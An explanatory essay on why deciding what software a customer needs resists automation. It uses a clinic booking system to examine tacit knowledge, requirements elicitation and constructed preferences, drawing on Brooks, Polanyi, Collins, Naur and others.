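# Why specifying what a customer wants resists automation: unwritten knowledge, product discovery and what AI systems can learn

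## The argument and the background it needs

Before anyone can build a program, someone has to decide what it should do. Software engineers call the result a specification, a statement precise enough to build from and test against. AI systems now write much of the world's new code, and their success has revived an old claim that people will go on deciding what programs should do. The reasoning is that a good specification depends on knowledge that particular customers hold, much of which is unwritten and little of which helps with the next customer.

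Who writes the code has changed quickly. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, released a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps) in February 2025. Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's production software then rose from single digits to more than 80% in May 2026, as iMasters reported in *Anthropic admite* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and Montoro (2026) reported newer figures from the prospectus in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of typing it. Anthropic does not define "contribution" in the prospectus.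 It could be a line, an edit or a bundle of edits, so the 80% and the 90% may not count the same thing. Anthropic is also among the heaviest users of its own product, so the average software firm is presumably some way behind.

### A clinic wants booking software

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic with four treatment rooms and one small waiting room wants to stop taking bookings by phone. The owner sends a developer, who might be a person or a coding agent, two sentences: "Patients should be able to book online. The system should remind them the day before." Each states a requirement, which is something the software must do or a condition it must meet.

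A competent developer can build a calendar from this request, with half-hour slots and a check that stops two patients from being booked into the same room at the same time. The owner never mentioned double booking. The check was an implicit requirement, one that the customer has but did not state, and the developer added it because every clinic needs it.

On its second day, the system books Mr. Hale at 10:00 and Mrs. Hale at 10:30. The Hales are going through a bitter divorce, and for two years the receptionist has booked them so that they don't meet in the waiting room. She also keeps apart two patients with new hips, because both need to be lifted by the same physiotherapist, who has a bad back. She has never made a list of these pairs. If the owner had asked for her booking rules, she might well have left them out, because she thinks of them as just part of filling in the diary.

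Elicitation is the work of finding out requirements from the people who have them, by interviewing them, observing them or showing them drafts. Someone who asks the receptionist which bookings she avoids may hear about the Hales. Someone who sits beside her for a morning may see her skip a free slot and ask why. In both cases, her answer needs more detail before it can serve as a specification. The interviewer still has to find out whether the rule applies when the Hales see different physiotherapists (it does, because they share the waiting room), how long a gap is enough, and what the website should show Mr. Hale when 10:30 is free but closed to him. The website cannot give him the reason, because that would tell him when his wife comes in. The receptionist never had to settle that point, since on the phone she would simply say that 10:30 had gone. The finished rule, which a tester can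 check, might read: the system must not offer either patient a slot that begins less than an hour before or after the start of the other's appointment, with any physiotherapist, and must display those slots as taken.

The owner then looks at a draft, sees the day's empty slots in gray, and for the first time wants the software to offer canceled appointments to patients who are waiting for one. The paper diary had gaps too, but the owner had never thought a diary could be used to fill them.

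All of this assumes that booking software was the right thing to build. Perhaps most of the phone calls come from patients who want to move an appointment, and a text message they could reply to would have solved the problem with a tenth of the effort. Product discovery is the work of finding out which product is worth building, before and while building it. Practitioners do this through regular contact with customers. In epicproduct.engineer's *Start with curiosity and talk to a customer* (2026), Teresa Torres, who coaches product teams, gives engineers the homework of having one real conversation with a customer, or observing one.

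### How a language model acquires information

These coding agents run on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more of it using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A fact about the clinic could reach such a model through training, context, or something the model does during the task.

Developers first train the model by running it over an enormous collection of text, code, images and records, called the training data, and adjusting its parameters step by step so that it predicts the material better. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks and the developers reinforce the behaviour that scores well. The parameters then normally stay fixed while customers use the model. Training gives the model broad knowledge, such as how calendar software handles daylight saving time, why clinics must prevent double booking, and that physiotherapy patients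 tend to come for a series of visits. The training data includes the Hales only if somebody wrote about them somewhere the developers collected text, and even then a single mention might have no usable effect on the model.

Context is the material that a user supplies, or that the model looks up, during a task. The clinic's owner could attach the staff handbook, a year of email and an export of the old diary. The model can use a private fact in these files immediately, with no change to its parameters. When the task ends, the model no longer has the fact unless someone has arranged to store it. But context of this sort contains only what somebody recorded, usually for some other purpose. The diary shows who came and when, but the reader has to work out why.

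An agent can also obtain information that was in no file when the task began. For example, it can run its own code and read the error message. If it had a way to contact the clinic, it could send the receptionist a question, or show her a draft and log what she changes. The model would process her answer like any other context, but she would have written it down because the agent asked.

### Brooks, Ng and Voss

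The argument that deciding what to build is the hard part is much older than language models. Its standard source is *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), an essay by Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina. Brooks used Aristotle's distinction between essence and accident to classify the difficulties of software. The essence of a program is a structure of interlocking concepts, made up of its data, the relations among them and its algorithms. Devising that structure and getting it right is hard whatever tools one uses. Accidental difficulties, such as awkward programming languages or slow machines, are part of the work today but not inherent to it. Brooks thought that the great advances up to then had all removed accidental difficulties. For example, high-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, had by most estimates raised productivity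 at least fivefold.

Let *a* be the share of all effort that goes on accidental tasks. A tool that eliminates this effort leaves 1 − *a* of the old work, so productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Productivity doubles if half the effort is accidental and rises fivefold if four-fifths is. A tenfold gain requires a share of nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that the share was anywhere near that high, and predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

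Brooks argued that deciding precisely what to build is the hardest of the essential tasks and the most crippling to get wrong. Clients "do not know what they want", and they usually do not know which questions they would have to answer either. Even a client who asks for a computerized copy of the existing paper system never wants exactly that. Brooks also argued that clients cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it, even with engineers to help them. He advised building prototypes early and developing the specification from the client's reactions.

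Brooks rejected artificial intelligence as a remedy, arguing that the hard thing about software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". The most advanced AI of the day was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules taken from human specialists. Brooks noted that building one requires finding articulate experts who know why they do things, then getting the rules out of them. The clinic's receptionist would not have met that requirement. Brooks was also skeptical of "automatic programming", in which a computer generates a program from a statement of the problem. It worked for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and the methods of solution are well known, but Brooks found it hard to imagine how it could spread to ordinary software. Coding agents now generate ordinary software every day from descriptions in plain English.

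That affects how much of Brooks's argument still applies here. Brooks defined the essence of software work to include designing and testing the whole conceptual structure, as well as working out what the client wants. Agents now do much of that design. People who invoke Brooks today are usually defending only the part about what the customer wants.

Brooks also wrote that firms could avoid the problem by buying a finished product. In the 1950s and 1960s, study after study found that firms would not use off-the-shelf packages for payroll or inventory because their needs were too particular. By the 1980s they readily bought such packages, even though their needs had, if anything, grown more diverse, because the price of computers had fallen sharply. A firm that bought a $2 million machine in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program, but a firm that bought a $50,000 office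 machine could not, so it changed its payroll procedures to suit the package.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches at Stanford and writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gave the argument its current slogan when he called product management, the work of deciding what to build, the new bottleneck. In *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, Ng (2025) wrote that the typewriter caused writer's block by making writing easier, and that coding agents have caused a "builder's block" in the same way. Slides for a Stanford lecture that autumn show the work as a loop in which a team builds something, gets feedback and builds again. Ng marked the feedback half as the part that now holds up the rest.

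Ng recommends having a product manager who has a good feel for users and can decide quickly. In one case, a team could not agree which of four features users would prefer, so it surveyed about 1,000 users. The answers contradicted Ng's guess. Ng advised using such results to correct one's mental picture of the users, which will guide many later decisions, rather than simply building the winning feature. Ng's later letter, *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, reports that some teams have moved from eight engineers per product manager to as few as one. The fastest teams Ng sees have engineers who understand users and make product decisions themselves.

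But a bottleneck is the slowest step at a given time, and Ng does not claim in his letters that this one is beyond automation. In the later letter, he also names marketing and legal review as bottlenecks. For example, a team can build in a day what the lawyers need a week to check. The practitioner Peppe Silletti makes a similarly modest claim in epicproduct.engineer's *AI is a tool, not a silver bullet* (2026), that shipping software has become cheaper while the risk of building the wrong thing is as large as before.

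The claim about permanence comes from Laurie Voss, a co-founder of npm, the service through which JavaScript programmers share code, and now head of developer relations at the AI company Arize. Voss (2026), in *We are all Product Engineers now*, tried to forecast ten years of the software industry from two assumptions, both of which the essay presents as large ones. Agents will take over the entire process of making software, including the parts they still do badly, and the demand for software has no practical ceiling. Voss then broke the cost of software into components and sorted them by how soon agents will have them:

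| Voss's label | Work under it |
|---|---|
| Collapsed | Writing code |
| Going soon | Reviewing code; maintaining it |
| Next on the chopping block | Shipping code to production; scaling up |
| Possibly safe | Deciding what to build; deciding what counts as good; making it delightful |

Voss calls deciding what to build the most durable part of the job, and is least sure about delight. The reason the list gives for the first claim is that Voss had not yet seen anyone use an agent to figure out what customers want. The essay's summary line makes the stronger claim that this work "can't be automated or scaled". A passage on the job market comes closer to explaining why. Economists distinguish codified knowledge, which people have set down in words, symbols or procedures that others can study, from tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words. Voss prefers to call them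 "stuff that's in the training data" and "stuff that isn't", and considers the distinction the same.

Voss uses a bakery as an example where this section uses a clinic. When a customer asks for a way to keep track of orders, Voss told the podcast host Conor Bronsdon, ten thousand programs fit the request but only one is right for a bakery. *Software Engineering is Dead. Long Live Product Engineering* (Bronsdon, 2026) adds that agents are much worse at drawing requirements out of a user than at writing code, though it recommends an add-on called "grill-me" as a way to get started. *AI Codes* (Bronsdon, 2026), the notes to the interview, describes the person who talks to the baker as the return of the systems analyst. It also records Voss's expectation that cheap code will make software for narrow trades worth building. This would reverse Brooks's payroll story, in which expensive custom code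 pushed firms into adapting to packages. If custom code costs next to nothing, many more firms can ask for a program that fits, and each such program needs a specification.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Put together from what they do write, it runs as follows.

1. A good specification depends on facts about a particular customer.
2. Many of these facts are unwritten.
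3. Some of them do not exist until the customer meets a product.
4. One customer's facts are a poor guide to the next customer's.
5. AI models learn from written data, and so cannot get these facts.

Premise 1 depends on what "good" means. The clinic's first calendar met both of the owner's stated requirements but was still wrong for the clinic. The premise's practical importance depends on how close a fit the customer insists on, as the payroll buyers found.

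In premise 2, "unwritten" covers both a fact the receptionist could tell anyone in ten seconds, such as the Hales' divorce, and any skill she could not put into words if she tried. People usually state the argument without separating the two, though eliciting them would require quite different methods.

Premise 3 is Brooks's point about prototypes, and it is stronger than premise 2. The receptionist knew about the Hales' divorce before anyone asked. But nobody had thought of offering canceled slots to waiting patients until the owner saw the gray boxes, so even a skillful interview beforehand could not have uncovered that wish.

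Premise 4 corresponds to the word "scaled" in Voss's summary line. If it were false and most clinics had much the same unwritten rules, a software company could learn the rules at a few clinics and sell the resulting software to all of them. A model trained on the records of those projects could then specify software for the next clinic without having to learn its rules first. If the premise is true, whoever writes the specification has to start over with each customer.

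Premise 5, the only one about AI, is ambiguous. On the narrowest reading, "learn" refers to training, and the premise means that facts nobody wrote down are missing from the model's parameters. On a wider reading, the facts are also missing from any files a customer could provide as context. On the widest, a model cannot get the facts by any route, including asking the receptionist, watching the desk or showing the owner a draft. Voss's remark about what is or isn't in the training data fits, on its face, the narrowest reading.

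### The weak conclusion and the strong one

People draw two different conclusions from these premises, often in the same sentence. The weak conclusion is that specifying software for a customer requires contact with that customer, whether by asking questions, observing them or having them try a draft. The strong conclusion is that a human has to make that contact.

The weak conclusion needs only the first four premises, which would apply just as well if AI did not exist. A brilliant human programmer who had read everything published on physiotherapy but never called the clinic would also have put the Hales side by side. The strong conclusion also needs premise 5, in its widest reading. If premise 5 establishes only that the Hales are missing from the training data, then an agent is in the same position as that programmer, and whether it could call the clinic remains an open question.

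The weak and strong conclusions are easy to confuse because both involve a human. When Voss asks how anyone would know what good looks like "short of asking a human", the human is the person who answers, such as the receptionist. The strong conclusion concerns the person who asks, the analyst or product engineer whose job is at stake. If only the weak conclusion is true, the clinic's receptionist still has to spend part of the morning answering questions, but a machine may be asking them.

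Ng mentions that systems for choosing online advertisements are already in constant contact with users, without a human making the individual choices. Such a system runs far more experiments in parallel than any product manager could review, and adjusts what it shows according to what people click. Ng limits the example to settings with a huge number of small decisions. For the few large decisions, such as which key feature to build next, Ng still prefers a person with a good mental model of the user.

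## Four ways a customer's knowledge can be unwritten

Much of what the clinic's staff know about booking is not in any file, for four different reasons. The receptionist has never had a reason to mention the Hales. She gives some callers an hour instead of the usual half hour and is nearly always right, but she cannot explain how she picks them. Everyone at the clinic uses "urgent" in much the same way, though nobody ever decided what it means. The physiotherapist with the bad back has asked the receptionist not to tell the owner about it, because the owner might cut his hours.

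People often call all of this "tacit". (Wishes that form only when a customer sees a product are a separate problem, since nobody holds them yet.)

### What Polanyi and Collins meant by "tacit"

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described how a cyclist stays upright. A rider who begins to fall to one side steers toward that side, and riding the curve pushes the bicycle back up. The slower the bicycle, the sharper the curve has to be. For a lean of angle θ at speed *v*, the radius of the curve is

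*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan θ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 18 kilometers an hour, a five-degree lean calls for a radius of about 29 meters, and at half that speed for about 7. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

Polanyi opens *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the example of recognizing faces. As Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. A witness can build a likeness from a police kit of drawn noses and mouths, but only by matching each drawing against a memory the witness could not have described. Polanyi concluded that "we can know more than we can tell", and also held that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge. Even a written rule is usable only if the reader can recognize the cases it covers.

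By Polanyi's standard, the Hales' divorce is not tacit, because the receptionist can tell anyone who asks. Laurie Voss's translation of "tacit" as whatever is missing from the training data doesn't match that standard. It would count the divorce as tacit because the training data doesn't include it, and it would exclude the skill of persuasive writing, which few good writers could explain, because the training data is full of examples.

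The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people relate to one another, as when one person keeps a secret or does not realize what the other needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as a sense of balance, is in a person's body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals have it only by taking part in that society. According to Chuma and colleagues' summary, Collins held that people can state the relational kind, machines can reproduce the somatic kind, and the collective kind will resist being made explicit for the foreseeable future.

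Collins's relational category is too broad for someone who has to write a specification. The receptionist who never thought to mention the Hales will talk freely about them once someone brings them up, but the physiotherapist who is hiding a bad back will change the subject. Splitting the category in two gives the four cases at the clinic.

### Knowledge nobody thought to mention

People normally leave things out when they talk. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, point out that tacit knowledge spares people from making everything "tediously and painstakingly explicit", provided they share an understanding of what they leave out. The receptionist and the physiotherapists share that understanding with each other but not with the developer, and neither side can easily tell where it stops.

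Their framework classifies a piece of knowledge by four conditions: whether its holder can bring it to mind, whether the holder could put it into words, whether anyone has done so, and whether it matters to the software. The rule about the Hales meets all but the third, since nobody has put it into words. For the developer it is an "unknown known", meaning the customer knows it and the developer doesn't know there is anything to ask about. The clinic's opening hours are a "known unknown", a gap the developer is aware of and can ask about.

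An interviewer can sometimes turn an unknown known into a known unknown by noticing an ambiguity. In 2016, requirements researchers building on this framework staged realistic interviews between an analyst and customers who wanted new software. Most of the problems came from context, and only a small part came from the ambiguities researchers usually look for in requirements documents, such as a word with two senses or a sentence that can be parsed two ways. Suppose the receptionist says she keeps "difficult" patients apart. An analyst who assumes she means rude patients will write down a wrong rule, but one who wonders whether she could also mean patients who are heavy to lift, or on bad terms with each other, will know to ask.

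The clinic might not avoid the problem even if everybody wrote down everything they knew. *Programming as Theory Building*, by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), gives a reason, though its subject is what programmers know about their own programs. It describes a group, A, that had written a successful compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. Group B wanted to extend the compiler to a slightly larger language on a different computer. B received the full documentation, the annotated code, much written discussion of the design and a promise of personal advice. B's programmers still proposed several major additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. These additions would have wrecked the design. A's members saw this instantly each time and suggested simple alternatives. Later programmers took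 over B's compiler without A's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

Naur argued that the people who write a program have a "theory" of it, meaning that they can explain and defend their work as well as do it. They can say which part of the world each piece of the program corresponds to, why it was written that way, and how to change the program to meet a new demand. Documents leave some of this out, however long they are. The clinic's finished rule about the Hales keeps their appointments at least an hour apart. Someone who knows why the rule exists would drop it when the clinic opens a second waiting room, but the rule doesn't mention waiting rooms. The receptionist could add that reason to the rule, but the next change at the clinic might depend on a different reason.

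The evidence is two cases that Naur had lived through or heard about from people who had. Still, the compiler case is useful to anyone trying to elicit requirements. A's programmers had failed to convey their understanding in writing, but they could apply it at once to a concrete proposal, so B got the compiler it wanted by showing A its drafts.

### Skills the holder cannot describe

If someone asks the receptionist how she chooses which patients get an hour, she says that older people need longer. But in the diary, an 84-year-old swimmer has half an hour and a 40-year-old man has a full hour. She may be responding to how slowly a caller speaks or how many times he apologizes.

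*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes studies in which people gave this kind of answer. In one, interviewers asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average share of students giving the target word doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they gave other explanations for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide.

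Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Few found the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier then casually set a cord swinging, and people typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless, and all of them credited that hint instead.

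Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgment by picking a cause that seems plausible, not by remembering how they made it. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible. "Older people need longer" looks like an explanation of this kind. But Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique of the stocking study, objects that the study tests whether people know what caused their decision, which is different from knowing the decision process itself. On that view, a shopper could accurately describe how she compared the fabrics without knowing that their position had biased the comparison.

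Newer evidence suggests that people know more about how they choose than earlier studies indicated. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in all. In the main studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw the same choices and could earn money for accuracy judged the weights less accurately. Participants were much less reliable when reporting their method, for instance whether they had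 simplified the choice by looking at a single attribute.

The receptionist's task is harder than the participants', because the researchers gave them a list of the nine attributes that could matter and nobody can give her one. If she responds to the number of apologies, that attribute may never occur to her. An interviewer would probably learn more by suggesting possible attributes or asking about one patient at a time than by asking for her rule.

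### Autor's paradox

If she can't state the rule, a programmer can't write it into the booking system. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used this difficulty to explain which jobs computers take. Engineers cannot program a computer to carry out a process they do not explicitly understand, so he reasoned that computers would take over "routine" tasks, whose rules can be written out in full, such as bookkeeping and repetitive factory work. They would struggle with "abstract" tasks, which call for persuasion or problem-solving, and with "manual" tasks, which call for adapting to one's surroundings or dealing with people face to face. Abstract tasks are typical of well-paid professional jobs and manual tasks of badly paid service jobs, so employment should shrink in the middle of the pay scale and grow at both ends. In the United States,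 the four middle-skill groups of occupations fell from 60% of employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012.

Autor also expected the tasks that machines cannot do to gain value as machines take over the rest. A construction worker who operates an excavator gets far more done than one with a shovel. Some people apply the same reasoning to software and expect product decisions to become more valuable as code costs less to produce.

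But Autor described two ways around the paradox. First, engineers can change the surroundings so that a task no longer needs the skill. In some online retailers' warehouses, robots that can do little more than carry shelves bring them to human workers, who pick out the goods. The clinic could similarly make every appointment 45 minutes long, which would waste some of the physiotherapists' time but mean the developer didn't have to learn what the receptionist knows. The second way is machine learning, in which a program infers from examples what nobody can spell out. No list of features picks out every chair and excludes every table, but a program can learn to recognize chairs from a large set of labeled pictures. In 2014, Autor found machine learning's results inconsistent and reported that computer scientists disagreed about whether it would match people or keep missing the most informative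 exceptions.

Autor's examples of tasks that people understand only tacitly included writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis. Language models now write persuasive paragraphs on request. Chuma and colleagues note that in July 2026 someone using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. The paradox still explains why the receptionist cannot hand over a rulebook, but it no longer gives much reason to think that a machine could not do what she does, if it had enough examples of her doing it. How much models can learn from such records is a separate question, and the clinic's records would come from only one receptionist.

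### Too much to write, or impossible to write?

Could somebody write the receptionist's rulebook if the clinic had unlimited time and patience? For bodily skills, Collins argues that the obstacle is practical. Physics completely explains how a bicycle stays up, and the only reason people can't use the explanation is that they can't calculate fast enough. Collins thought that a person could balance by following written instructions in very weak gravity, where a rider would topple slowly. A machine that calculates quickly can do this on an ordinary street.

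Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, rejects this answer, arguing that tacit knowledge cannot be written down at any length. The main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic some 2,300 years old. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, which depends on the wrist's previous angle. These interdependent quantities vary continuously, while if-then rules deal with separate cases, so Cheng concludes that no number of rules could capture the skill. Cheng also cites the history of expert systems, whose builders interviewed specialists for years but failed to write down what made those specialists experts.

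I think the argument proves too much. The acceleration of each planet depends continuously on the positions of all the others, yet Newton's law of gravity fits on one line. So we can still write down a process whose quantities depend on each other, though we may not be able to work it out in our heads. The failure of expert systems shows that interviews produced inadequate rules, not that no adequate rules exist. Cheng also concedes, when first discussing the cook, that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case and that the difficulty is practical, which is close to Collins's position.

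It makes little difference to the clinic who is right. Cheng believes that language models have the kind of skill nobody can write down as rules, and that they acquired it much as an apprentice does, through practice and correction. Collins thinks that machines can reproduce bodily skills. Neither view gives the receptionist a way to dictate her skill to a developer or rules out a machine learning it from examples.

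The same point weakens a step in Naur's argument. Naur held that a programmer's theory depends on seeing similarities that nobody can reduce to criteria, as with faces, tunes and the taste of wine. He inferred that the theory is "inextricably bound to human beings". But computers now recognize faces without anyone supplying the criteria. Even if Naur was right that no set of rules could express the theory, that doesn't show that only a human could have it.

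### Knowledge that a group holds

At the clinic, a woman who cannot put on her own shoes counts as urgent, as does a footballer with a match on Saturday if he plays for the town, but a runner with a marathon next week does not. Each physiotherapist would define "urgent" a little differently, but they agree on nearly every caller. The receptionist learns what it means by squeezing people in and adjusting according to whether a physiotherapist complains. New staff get it wrong for a few months. The meaning also changes, so a definition that was accurate in spring may be out of date by autumn.

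This is Collins's collective tacit knowledge on a small scale. Collins conceded that machines could master balancing a bicycle, but thought riding one in traffic was different because it depends on conventions about who gives way to whom, which vary by place and change over time.

The economist Michael Piore describes something similar in factories in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work*. Engineers install new machinery and gradually hand it over to workers with less formal training. The workers come to understand the machinery in their own way, which they have great trouble putting into words, and they often alter the equipment or their arrangements with colleagues. In large public agencies, officials with wide discretion learn to treat similar cases as their colleagues do. Piore argues that analysts miss this knowledge when they break a job down into separate tasks, because it lies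 in how the tasks fit together. A developer who specified "take the call", "choose a slot" and "confirm" as separate tasks would leave out the grumbling.

Piore compares tacit knowledge to language, which a community shares and keeps changing, and which no grammar book fully captures. But language models have learned the conventions of many languages from text, without belonging to any community of speakers. So Collins's pessimism about collective knowledge looks too strong where a large society has written a great deal. It is more justified for a clinic where seven people use a word in their own way and almost never write it down.

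### Knowledge people keep to themselves

The physiotherapist with the bad back knows which requirement the software has to meet and could state it in a sentence. He may even have texted it to the receptionist. The requirement counts as unwritten only because the developer will never see it.

*Unknown knowns* (2011), a one-page conference paper on requirements engineering, gives four reasons a customer's knowledge may not reach the analyst. The customer may withhold it deliberately for some perceived advantage, withhold it by accident because its value is not obvious, try to express it and fail, or not realize they have it. The list omits knowledge that only a group holds.

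People withhold knowledge for reasons other than embarrassment. Two of the clinic's physiotherapists compete for private patients, who pay more, and neither will explain why new ones tend to come to him. The receptionists and physiotherapists blame each other for missed appointments. The receptionists think patients give up because the physiotherapists run late, and the physiotherapists think the receptionists forget to remind people. A developer who asks why patients don't turn up will hear one explanation or the other, depending on who answers.

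Software gives people a further reason to keep quiet, because it can expose what they are hiding. A screen that lists each physiotherapist's bookings would let the owner see who never lifts two heavy patients in a row. A developer who learns the secret still has to find a requirement that protects it. One solution is to limit heavy lifting for all the physiotherapists, so that the rule doesn't identify anyone.

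### A question, an observation, membership or trust

Someone has to ask a question to learn about the Hales, and a general question about booking rules probably wouldn't bring them up. Showing her a draft of Tuesday's bookings with the Hales side by side would work better, just as Group A could correct a proposal when they saw it. An AI agent could also show her a draft like this if it recognized the need.

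Learning how the receptionist assigns the long appointments requires observation. In *Knowns and unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) studied software for maritime surveyors through nine interviews and more than 80 hours of observing prospective users, and concluded that observation is costly but uncovers essential information. Sometimes the observer has to try the work too. When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread-making machine in 1985, the team could not get the dough right, so the software developer Ikuko Tanaka apprenticed herself to a hotel's head baker. After imitating him for a while, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The team needed another year of trials to build a machine that did the same. At the clinic, an observer would need to hear the calls, see which slots the receptionist chose, and find out afterward which patients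 had really needed the hour. A machine could do that from recordings, if the clinic made them and the patients agreed. But observers in Morris and colleagues' studies judged the weights behind a choice less accurately than the person who had made it, so any observer should also ask the receptionist why a particular caller got an hour.

To learn what "urgent" means, a newcomer more or less has to join the group that uses the word. They have to decide what is urgent, make mistakes in front of people who care about the result, and keep doing so as the meaning shifts. Naur similarly recommended that programmers joining a project work closely with people who already have the theory. An AI agent that took some of the calls could also receive corrections, provided someone had arranged for it to store them, but it would miss those the receptionist picks up in person, such as a colleague's raised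 eyebrow.

The physiotherapist will mention the bad back only if he trusts whoever is asking. A credible promise about what will happen to his answer helps more here than skill at interviewing. A human consultant and an AI agent start with the same disadvantage, because the owner is paying for both. The physiotherapist would want to know who can read the notes before telling either of them anything.

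## Wants that take shape only when the customer sees a product

The clinic's owner wanted a waiting list for canceled appointments only after seeing the empty slots shown in gray in the draft. The argument's third premise, taken strictly, is that wants like this do not exist until the customer sees a product.

But perhaps the owner already had this preference before seeing the product. The owner has always hated paying a physiotherapist to sit in an empty room, and anyone who knew that might have predicted the reaction to the gray boxes. A preference that exists before anyone asks about it is called latent, while one that a person forms in the act of choosing, from the options in front of them, is called constructed. An interviewer could in principle uncover a latent preference through conversation alone, or infer it from the owner's behavior. If the preference was constructed, there was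 nothing to uncover beforehand, and a different first draft might have led the owner to want something else.

### A test of order

Suppose a company that sells booking software to clinics can afford to build either a waiting list or a text message that patients can answer to move an appointment, but not both. The company recruits 200 clinic owners and splits them at random into two groups. One group tries a prototype of the waiting list first and the text message second, and the other group tries them in reverse order. Each owner then picks one.

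If the owners' preferences were latent and the prototypes merely revealed them, about the same share of each group should choose the waiting list. Suppose that 60 of the 100 owners who saw it first chose it, compared with 40 of the 100 who saw it second. Chance aside, the order then decided the choice for at least 20 owners in every hundred, so their preferences were at least partly constructed. The true number could be higher, because owners swayed in opposite directions would cancel out.

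A bored owner might pick whichever prototype came first, so the company should ask again a week later to see whether the difference lasts. The test also cannot rule out construction. If every owner forms the same new want on seeing the same screens, the groups will agree even though nobody had that want beforehand. The test only works on groups, because a single clinic's owner can see the first draft for the first time only once.

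### Preference reversals

The classic evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling, where people's preferences depended on the form of the question rather than the order. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. One bet was nearly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, which pays $3.95 on average. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, which pays $3.94 on average.

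In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but in 83% of the cases where students had chosen the safe bet, they asked more for the long shot, and 127 of the 173 did so every time. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time. The students had rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs where they later contradicted themselves as in the other pairs.

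Could these have been slips? Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that each response came from a single true preference, which favors the safe bet with probability *p*, and that people make random errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let *a* be the share of responses that favor the safe bet both times and *d* the share that favor the long shot both times. Let *b* be the share that choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, and *c* the reverse. The error rates then drop out of the algebra, leaving

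*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

The left side can't exceed 0.25. The right side was about 0.29 in the first experiment and above 0.25 in the other two, so no value of *p* fits. The nearest possible value of *p* is one half, which would require *b* and *c* to be equal, but in the first experiment they were 42.5% and 3.1%.

Reversals became less common when the researchers asked 66 students how much they would pay for each bet, instead of how much they would sell it for. Students who had chosen the safe bet then priced the long shot higher about half the time. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They answered everything three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones. They still reversed in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet.

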